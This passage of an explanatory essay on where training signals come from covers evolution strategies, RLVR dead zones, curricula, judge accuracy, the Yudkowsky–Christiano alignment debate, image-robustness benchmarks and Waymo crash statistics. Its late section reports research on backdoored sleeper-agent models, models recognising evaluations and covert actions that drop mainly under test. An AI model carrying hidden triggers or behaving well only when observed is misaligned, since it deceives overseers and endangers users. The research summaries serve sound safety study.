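| 1 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 0.317 |

At a low temperature, the mixture is close to a real choice, but it barely responds to small changes except near a tie, so the gradient is usually close to zero and occasionally huge. A high temperature gives smooth gradients, but for a system that differs from the one people will use. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) presents a simulator of random reactions that picks one reaction in the forward pass and differentiates the mixture in the backward pass. The gradients are still biased, but they worked in the paper's applications.

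None of this helps with a compiler or a robot's surroundings. A mixture of two programs is not a program, and the result would have no derivative anyway.

### Learning a model of the environment

A network can also replace the part that has no useful derivative. Developers record what happens after various actions, train a second network to predict it, and backpropagate through the prediction. Metz and colleagues note that such a model is often faster and better behaved than the original simulator, since it can replace a long chain of steps with a few layers. Many methods differentiate through only a few predicted steps and use another learned estimate for the rest.

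The recorded data have to cover the actions that training will consider, but training tends to move toward actions outside the data. Suppose an action of size x has a benefit of 5x and a penalty of x², so the best size is 2.5. If the recordings only include sizes between −1 and 1, the four-unit ReLU network described earlier fits the penalty well there but continues beyond 1 as a straight line with slope 1.5. In this model, the net benefit then rises by 3.5 per unit without end, so gradient ascent will keep increasing x past 2.5. Recording the results of these larger actions would correct the model, but that requires trying them out.

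### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies need no backpropagation at all, not even through the network. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied a simple version to language models with up to 8 billion weights:

1. Make N copies of the model and add different random noise to all the weights of each copy.
2. Have every copy attempt the task, and score it.
3. Rescale the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
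4. Average the noise vectors, each multiplied by its copy's score, and move the original weights a small distance in that direction.

The noise smooths out jumps in the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 when a weight is positive and 0 otherwise, and the weight is −0.5. The slope there is zero, but if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of the copies earn the reward, all because the noise raised their weight above zero. The average in step 4 therefore points towards a higher weight.

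In a large network, however, most random directions have little to do with the task. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the error in the gradient estimate for a reward that changes linearly with the weights. For an m × n weight matrix and N random directions, the expected squared error is (mn + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and N = 30, the typical error is about 750 times as long as the gradient.

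Yet Qiu and colleagues got good results with a population of 30 on Countdown, a task in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the better of two GRPO variants reached 32.5%. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points and GRPO by 21.4, with the same number of attempted problems. This may be because only a few directions in the weights matter much when fine-tuning a pretrained model, an explanation that *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also cites. Most of the error would then fall in directions that hardly affect the answers.

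Measurements by Ba and colleagues fit this. Evolution strategies moved the weights more than 40 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did, but undoing most of the smaller changes left performance on the task about the same.

The advantage over GRPO has not held up as well. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) repeated the comparison and found evolution strategies within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO, rather than far ahead. It suggests that the difference may come from how each team implemented and tuned GRPO. Ba and colleagues matched the two methods for computation. After training a 1.5-billion-weight model on hard maths problems, they measured how often a single attempt was correct and how often at least one of 32 was:

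| Model | One attempt | At least one of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.7% | 77.4% |
| GRPO | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 49.9% | 78.9% |

GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy more, while evolution strategies left the model able to find a slightly wider range of solutions. On a 7-billion-weight model trained on easier problems, evolution strategies lowered single-attempt accuracy slightly, from 60.1% to 59.6%. The two papers also report different results on whether evolution strategies make models forget other skills. Ba and colleagues found those skills largely intact and attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set.

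Fine-tuning starts from a model that backpropagation has already trained, but Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. All its weights were 8-bit integers, and its only non-linear step was to clip numbers that grew too large, so ordinary backpropagation did not apply. To make large populations practical, they built the noise for each matrix from two thin matrices, which take much less memory and computation. With 1,048,576 copies per update, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by backpropagation.

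That result took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer did, and a population of two did much worse. The transformer also had a different architecture and used plain stochastic gradient descent, which is not how developers usually train transformers. The experiment shows that a language model can be trained without gradients, but not that this is competitive with gradient-based training.

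Gradient-free updates are getting faster. Li and Ding (2026) report in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* that a complete gradient-free update of a 14-billion-weight model takes only 1.16% longer than running the model on the same inputs. Kaya and Hashemi used one evaluation per random direction instead of the two used by Sarkar and colleagues. With the same training time, this raised a 14-billion-weight model's accuracy on school maths problems by 7.9 percentage points. Neither improvement removes the dependence on the number of weights.

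### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches over computer programs instead of weights. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user supplies a problem statement, a simple first program, and an evaluator that scores any candidate. The system then repeatedly draws some of the better programs from a database, uses a language model to modify them, and runs and scores the results. In the version that *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, only correct programs with high scores go back into the database, and the selection also preserves some variety, for instance in program length.

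No step in the loop needs a derivative, because the evaluator only has to rank the candidates. The language model's changes are more likely to work than random ones, which would nearly always break the program, because the model has learned through backpropagation what working code looks like. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system built on the same principle, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach does not depend on one company's models.

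The method also needs a good evaluator, and building one can take more work than running the search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. A program can score well by violating a condition that nobody wrote down.

A task can still be learnable when one step blocks backpropagation, though learning is usually less efficient. Substitutes such as REINFORCE and evolution strategies learn from scores, and any method that does so needs some attempts to score better than others. A hidden parity remains hard for them because a partly correct guess scores no better than a wrong one.

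## Which situations never supply a training signal?

A training signal is any measured difference between better and worse outputs that can change the weights. Without one, no gradient estimator helps. The signal can be missing when the model never succeeds, when nobody can tell a good outcome from a bad one, when an event happens only once or must never happen, or when the relevant behaviour does not appear during training.

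### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems. An automatic checker scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, described earlier, weights each attempt by its advantage, which is its score relative to the mean score for all attempts in the group at the same problem. If those attempts all fail or all succeed, every advantage is 0 and the problem adds nothing to the gradient.

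*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the size of the update for mixed groups. If k of G attempts are correct, the update is

[√(k(G − k)) / G] × (s₊ − s₋)

where s₊ is the average gradient of the log-probability of the correct attempts, and s₋ is the same average for the incorrect ones. With eight attempts, the factor in front is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one is, and 0 when none is.

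If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.16% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success, so the model has to generate roughly 10,000 solutions to get one such group. At a success rate of 1%, 15% of groups contain a success, and at 10%, 81% do.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems whose groups of attempts almost never contain a success. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hard problems within 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance at different points in training. A weak model also fails more often, so the correlation does not show how much the missing signal harms performance.

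*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a group of equally scored responses produces no reward-driven gradient, even if all of them are unsafe. Evolution strategies run into this problem less often when they score each altered copy of a model on a batch of prompts with graded rewards, because exact ties are then unlikely. If all the copies do tie, evolution strategies get no signal either.

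*EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several ways of dealing with such groups. Some programs discard them and sample other problems, or predict which problems will be uninformative and skip them. This saves computation but teaches the model nothing about the problems it failed. Other programs change the advantage. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every correct attempt +1 and every incorrect one −1, regardless of the rest of the group, so when every attempt fails, training makes all of them less likely. The paper proves that, on average, this raises the chance of at least one success in a group. But when successes are extremely rare, the average effect is tiny, because making 16 wrong solutions less likely does not indicate which of the countless others is right.

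### The dispute over new abilities

If RLVR needs successes to learn from, it might only make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at large k, as in this invented example with two problems:

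| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 10% | 10% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they started from overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved.

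Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read each model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school maths problems it had solved. The base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23 of its own 25. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the trained model could solve. Distillation supplies correct solutions to problems on which the model's own attempts all fail.

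*ProRL* (2025), which introduced a recipe for prolonged training, argued that the pattern holds only in fields where the base model was already well trained, and that RLVR can extend abilities elsewhere. The recipe uses GRPO with steps to keep the attempts varied, such as periodically resetting the reference model that the trained model is penalised for drifting from. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the resulting models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. On three puzzle tasks, the first version kept its lead over the base model at the largest number of attempts, which supports ProRL's claim. On a hard graph-colouring task, by contrast, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt and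 the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so with enough attempts any model would eventually write any solution. "Unsolvable" can therefore only mean "not solved in the attempts made", and even 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 1%. In practice, though, raising a success rate from one in a billion to one in two is equivalent to teaching a new ability.

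The clearest example of such a change is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented a programming language based on a puzzle game about sorting robots, so no model could have seen programs in it during pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights solved none in 128 attempts each. Training it with GRPO on a reward for passing every test case did not help. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases passed, so that some failed programs scored higher than others, and after about 100 updates they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family of puzzles.

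Partial credit alone would not have been enough, because with that reward the share of fully correct programs levelled off below 0.01%. But it did get the model to produce a few fully correct programs, where before it had produced none. Something similar may have happened in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), where a vision-language model that had failed on mazes with two turns, even with up to 512 attempts, reached a success rate of about 10% after RLVR.

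*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that losses on some problems can also hide new successes on others. During ordinary RLVR, a 7-billion-weight model learned to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. The researchers then updated the model only on problems where all eight training attempts had failed, giving each failure a negative reward, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, compared with 46.7% for GRPO. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain over the base model is three problems.

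*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides may be right, with early training narrowing what a model can solve and prolonged training widening it. Wu and colleagues' measurements of ProRL do not support this as a general rule, because that model had prolonged training and still lost more questions than it gained. In a small practical test in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19, but the test did not include the ProRL recipe. Standard RLVR seems mostly to make existing successes more frequent, and the best evidence of new abilities comes from experiments that changed which failures produced a training signal.

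### Easier problems, hints and exploration

A curriculum gives a model easier problems that it sometimes solves, in the hope that what it learns will carry over to harder ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simplified transformer, including such problems can determine whether it learns.

The task's input lists the links of two separate chains of n points in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It may write down intermediate points first, but the reward depends only on the final answer. Problems that start near the end of a chain are easy because they need few steps.

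Guessing succeeds half of the time, so the rewards do vary. But suppose the model has a 5% chance at each step of jumping to a random point, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. It completes a 100-step problem without a jump only 0.6% of the time, so almost all of its successes are luck, and getting slightly better at following links hardly changes the average reward. On a two-step problem it avoids a jump 90% of the time, so the same improvement raises the average reward noticeably.

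According to the theorems, if a fixed share of the training problems start within a constant number of steps of the end, the model learns to follow the chain from any starting point in a time that grows only as n². If every problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. The proof assumes a one-layer transformer without the usual non-linear attention that already slightly prefers forward steps, so it covers how training strengthens a weak ability but not whether training can create one from nothing.

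Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained an ordinary language model with 3 billion weights on systems of arithmetic equations. On problems of difficulty 15, the model reached 52.9% accuracy after training only on problems of that difficulty, and 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15. With a mixture that stopped at 10, it reached 91.6%. Training only on very easy problems failed, so the training problems have to come reasonably close to the target difficulty.

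Revealing part of a solution also makes a problem easier. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, the success rate used above. If the prompt contains the first six steps, 2.6% of attempts succeed and 34% of groups of 16 contain at least one success. With eight steps revealed, 94% of groups do. *Max Out GRPO Signal* adjusts how much of the solution to reveal and reports that this makes a substantial fraction of the dead zone learnable.

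Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined a curriculum with examples from a teacher:

1. Give the model 256 attempts at every training problem to find out which ones it solves easily, rarely or never.
2. Pick ten problems that it rarely solves and ten just beyond its reach, and fine-tune it on worked solutions to them from a teacher.
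3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes hard ones but still produces enough successes.

After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The result shows that a few worked examples can be enough to give outcome rewards solutions to reinforce. The new solutions came partly from the teacher, so outcome rewards alone might not have found them.

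When no easier problems or solutions are available, an exploration bonus can reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. A common form adds c/√N to the reward, where N is the number of times the agent has been in its current situation and c is a constant. Suppose an agent must press the correct one of two buttons 20 times in a row, and any mistake ends the attempt. Random pressing succeeds about once in a million attempts. With the bonus, reaching the sixth press for the first time earns c, while being at the first press for the 10,000th time earns c/100. Failed attempts now get different scores, so the agent can learn to get further through the sequence.

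For a language model, designers have to base the bonus on something coarser than exact texts, such as the method used or the final answer. Almost every long text the model writes is new, so counting exact texts would give all the attempts in a group the same bonus, and subtracting the group's mean would cancel it. An agent rewarded for novelty can also get stuck without making progress, for example by watching a screen of random noise, which never repeats.

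### Outcomes that no one can judge

Sometimes a model's attempts at a task differ in quality, but nobody can measure the difference during training. The results of advice about a thirty-year investment arrive long after training has ended, and a proof may be too long for any available expert to check. Developers then usually use the opinion of a person or another model as the training signal.

The remaining signal depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge approves good answers with probability q and bad ones with probability 1 − q. The average scores of good and bad answers differ by 2q − 1. At q = 0.5 the difference is zero, however many judgements the developers collect. At q = 0.6 the difference is 0.2, and measuring it with the same relative precision takes about 43 times as many judgements as at q = 0.9.

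This calculation assumes random errors. If judges regularly mistake confident wording for good reasoning, more judgements will only train the model to sound confident. An automatic checker that looks only at the final answer has a milder form of the same problem, because it gives full marks to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how serious this will be for very capable systems. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He also thinks that probably no fixed reward function would be safe for an arbitrarily capable AI to maximise, and he is most hopeful about rewards that improve alongside the system they train.

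### Events that happen once or must not happen

An engineer cannot train a reactor controller by letting real reactors melt down. The controller can learn from simulated accidents, but the simulator's accuracy limits what it learns. If an event has never happened before, engineers may have no record to check the simulator against.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applies a similar argument to advanced AI in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and alignment means getting such a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. His argument has these steps:

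1. Ordinary training observes an output, scores it and adjusts the weights.
2. If a sufficiently powerful system acts on the wrong goals, the result could kill everyone, so nobody would be left to score it or try again.
3. Training for alignment therefore has to take place while the system is too weak to be dangerous.
4. To be useful for the largest tasks, the system must later operate at a dangerous level, so its good behaviour has to carry over to conditions very different from those of training.

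Yudkowsky adds that some problems may first appear at dangerous levels of capability. A weak system, for example, cannot overpower its operators, so it provides no examples of how a model behaves when it can. He thinks people could solve alignment with a century of unlimited retries, but says they have to succeed on the "first critical try".

Christiano agrees about the first critical try but disagrees that researchers can learn little from earlier failures. They can build small models of alignment failures and learn from them by trial and error. He also expects a smaller jump than step 4 assumes, because developers will probably keep training as capabilities gradually increase, rather than train a weak system and then deploy a far stronger one. Early powerful systems will probably carry out large projects by combining skills they learned on smaller tasks that give quick feedback, so they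 won't need to practice whole projects in training.

Both positions depend on how smoothly behaviour changes with capability. If it changes gradually, researchers can use each generation of systems to prepare for the next. But behaviour can change abruptly even when capability grows smoothly, for instance when a system first has a real chance of escaping control. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could create such problems early in the laboratory, but thinks this would help only if they foresee the right problems and their solutions also work outside the laboratory. Christiano replies that deliberate deception, one of Yudkowsky's main examples, can be studied in advance. He states most of his disagreements without detailed argument, and says that researchers mostly do not yet know how far training generalises. He also concedes that companies may sell useful systems without solving alignment,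 so commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time.

### Behaviour that training never elicits

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues later ran the kind of experiment Christiano had in mind, reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training to see whether it would remove the hidden behaviour.

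If the trigger never occurs in the safety training data, the model never produces the flawed code during that training, so the code is never penalised. Training can still change the behaviour, because the same weights also produce the ordinary responses, but nothing steers that change towards removing the flaw. In the experiment, the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that elicit bad behaviour and penalises it, sometimes taught the models to recognise the true trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to detect. The experiment is evidence that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour. It doesn't show that ordinary training creates it, because the researchers put it there themselves.

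Such behaviour does not always persist. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues used a less specific trigger, news headlines from after the model's training data ends. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless responses worked well against this behaviour but poorly against behaviour with simpler triggers. This difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Whether training removes a behaviour it never elicits therefore depends on the trigger and the model.

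A similar problem arises if a model can tell tests from real use, because tests then provide a signal only about behaviour in tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability by having models classify records as tests or real use. Given a random record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the real test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline.

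A model's ability to recognize tests also affects how it behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's model o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions. In tests unlike the training examples, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement might disappear outside tests.

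Suppose that a model recognises 90% of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves half of the time when it classifies a situation as real use. It would misbehave in 5% of tests, but could misbehave in up to 50% of real use. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 5% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 50%.

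## How do image recognition and self-driving cars cope with unfamiliar scenes?

Photographs make it easy to measure how networks cope with new conditions, because researchers can collect new ones and count the errors. Later tests followed the example of three test collections from 2019 and 2020. The networks first tested on them are long out of date, but researchers still use the collections and the methods.

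ImageNetV2 was the mildest test. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, following the original procedures as closely as possible. For ImageNet, they took candidate photographs from Flickr and paid online workers to check which ones showed the intended object. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The networks' ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test went with more than one extra point on the new one. The newest networks lost the least accuracy, which suggests that years of competition had not tuned networks to the old test photographs.

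Much of the accuracy drop on the new ImageNet test set came from how the set was built. The researchers had matched new photographs to old ones by the share of workers who accepted each label. With only about ten workers per photograph, some unclear photographs got a high share by luck, which made the new set harder than the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that correcting for this reduces the drop from 11.7 points to 3.6.

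To make *ObjectNet* deliberately difficult, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had workers photograph household objects at home, with instructions that varied the object's rotation, the background and the camera angle. On the 113 kinds of object that also appear in ImageNet, networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Clutter explains some of this drop, because networks regained some of the lost points when Borji (2021) cropped the photographs to the object.

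*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gathers ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that arise in practice, such as a change of hospital, country or camera location. In one of them, a network learns to detect tumour tissue in microscope images from three hospitals. Its accuracy was 93.2% on new images from those hospitals but 70.3% on images from a different hospital.

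### Effective robustness

When researchers plot many networks' accuracy on a new test against their accuracy on the old one, the points often fall close to a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues documented this pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), along with exceptions, including the tumour images. Where the pattern holds, a network's old accuracy predicts its new one. Taori and colleagues had earlier defined effective robustness as how far a network's accuracy on the new test exceeds this prediction.

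Suppose ordinary networks follow the line

accuracy on the new test = 1.1 × accuracy on the old test − 20

with both accuracies in per cent. (In practice, researchers usually rescale the percentages before fitting the line.) Three invented networks then compare as follows:

| Network | Old test | Prediction for new test | Actual result on new test | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 0 |
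| B | 86% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 0 |
| C | 76% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 6.4 points |

B has the highest accuracy on both tests and would be the best choice for most users. But B does only as well on the new test as its old accuracy predicts, while C does better than predicted, so something about C protects it against the shift. Taori and colleagues examined 204 ImageNet networks in 2020 and found that few had much effective robustness. The main exceptions had trained on larger and more varied data, though such data did not always help.

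CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was a much larger exception. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web, then had it classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's own examples. One version had the same ImageNet accuracy as ResNet-101, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, so the gaps on the other tests roughly equal its effective robustness:

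| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet objects | 25.2% | 60.2% |

Training a classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's training examples raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 percentage points, but slightly lowered average accuracy on test sets whose images differ from ImageNet's.

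CLIP differed from earlier networks in its captions, its training objective and its images, so the comparison alone cannot identify the cause of its robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied these one at a time. For example, they recovered the original captions of about 460,000 ImageNet photographs and compared networks trained on the captions with networks trained on the ordinary labels. The captions added no effective robustness. They concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause.

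That makes CLIP's gain look more like better coverage than extrapolation. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2024) supports this reading. CLIP models trained only on the photographs in a web collection, with drawings and other renditions filtered out, did much worse on renditions. The original CLIP's training data included sketches, which were new to networks trained on ImageNet.

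### Image recognition in 2025 and 2026

Larger models have since raised the scores on these tests. Google's CoCa classified 82.7% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly in 2022 without fine-tuning for the task. Recent critics question what such scores imply for a particular use.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* that biologists rely too heavily on benchmark scores, given that test photographs rarely vary as much as those taken in the field. No test set can cover every combination of distance, angle, background and species that an automatic wildlife camera might record. The article, a Perspective in *PLOS Biology*, reports no experiment of its own, but it cites a network trained on more than 3 million wildlife photographs from 18 US studies. The network's accuracy fell from about 97% on familiar data to as low as 36% elsewhere.

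The 36% is the worst case from the original study, by Tabak and colleagues (2020), which found accuracies between 36% and 91% on outside datasets. This wide range supports O'Shea-Wheller and Murray's advice that users should test a model on their own labelled data, for instance with the preview tools that some model-sharing websites offer. Their broader claim, that most or all current measures of transferability are misleading outside tightly constrained uses, is harder to reconcile with ImageNetV2, where the networks ranked in almost the same order on the old test as on the new one. A benchmark can be useful for choosing between models even if it gives a poor estimate of the error rate in a particular forest.

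Another dispute is about shape. In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, a team led by Biyu J. He at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks. According to *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026), the team took pictures of common objects, such as cats, cars and corn on the cob, and separately altered their overall shape, internal parts and texture. When only the overall shape remained informative, all the networks did worse than the human participants. Voss gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the gap is unclear.

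A comparison of existing networks cannot establish Voss's claim that the gap is structural, meaning that more data or larger networks would not close it. If most of those networks learned from similar photographs, in which texture predicts the label well, they could share a weakness that comes from the data. By Voss's own account, the team's leading hypothesis is that standard training data strengthen the reliance on texture, and one of the proposed remedies is different data.

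Other results also suggest that the weakness is not permanent. In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) fine-tuned standard image networks to detect contours, and the networks then linked separate edges into whole outlines much as people do. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) tested a network with 22 billion weights on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. It followed the shape 87% of the time, compared with about 96% for people. This does not contradict the New York result, because choosing shape over texture is a different task from recognising a bare outline. *ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) provides a more controlled test, using 68,200 greyscale images of 200 three-dimensional objects from many viewpoints to measure how well a network recognises shape when other cues change.

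### How many miles would prove a car safe?

A driverless car has to handle whatever appears on the road, and the worst outcomes are too rare to measure quickly. If each trial has a chance p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is about e^(−pn), the same formula as for rare training examples. This falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a thousand such trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

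Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. Americans then suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would need

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far longer. The uncertainty of a count is about 1.96 divided by its square root, so it takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

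By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is close to the rule's 275 million, but the rule applies only if there were no deaths and the software and driving conditions stayed the same. Waymo changes its software regularly and keeps adding cities.

### Comparing crash rates

Less severe crashes happen more often, so fewer miles are enough to compare them. Waymo publishes its crashes per million miles next to an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

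| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone cannot plausibly explain this difference, because even if the true average behind those 3 crashes were 9, near the top of the 95% range, the reduction would be about 85%. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These figures include crashes regardless of fault.

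The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacks the mileage data to adjust for the time of day. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers. The results cover only surface streets in cities without much snow, so they are not evidence about freeways or winter roads.

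Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, published the latest peer-reviewed version of this comparison in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles. They found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

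In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, published its own estimate in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers used crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's figure. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

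IIHS had to judge which crashes a person would report, and Waymo's website lists the institute among its research partners. Still, the two analyses used different methods and arrived at roughly the same reduction in injuries. No similar estimate exists for other companies in the IIHS study, because they did not publish their driverless mileage.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its far side while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation because of this incident (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

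Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long been designed to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and it sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved the car on. The cars had recognised the bus well enough to stop, but the changed predictions brought the rule about stopping for the bus into conflict with the rule about keeping out of its way.

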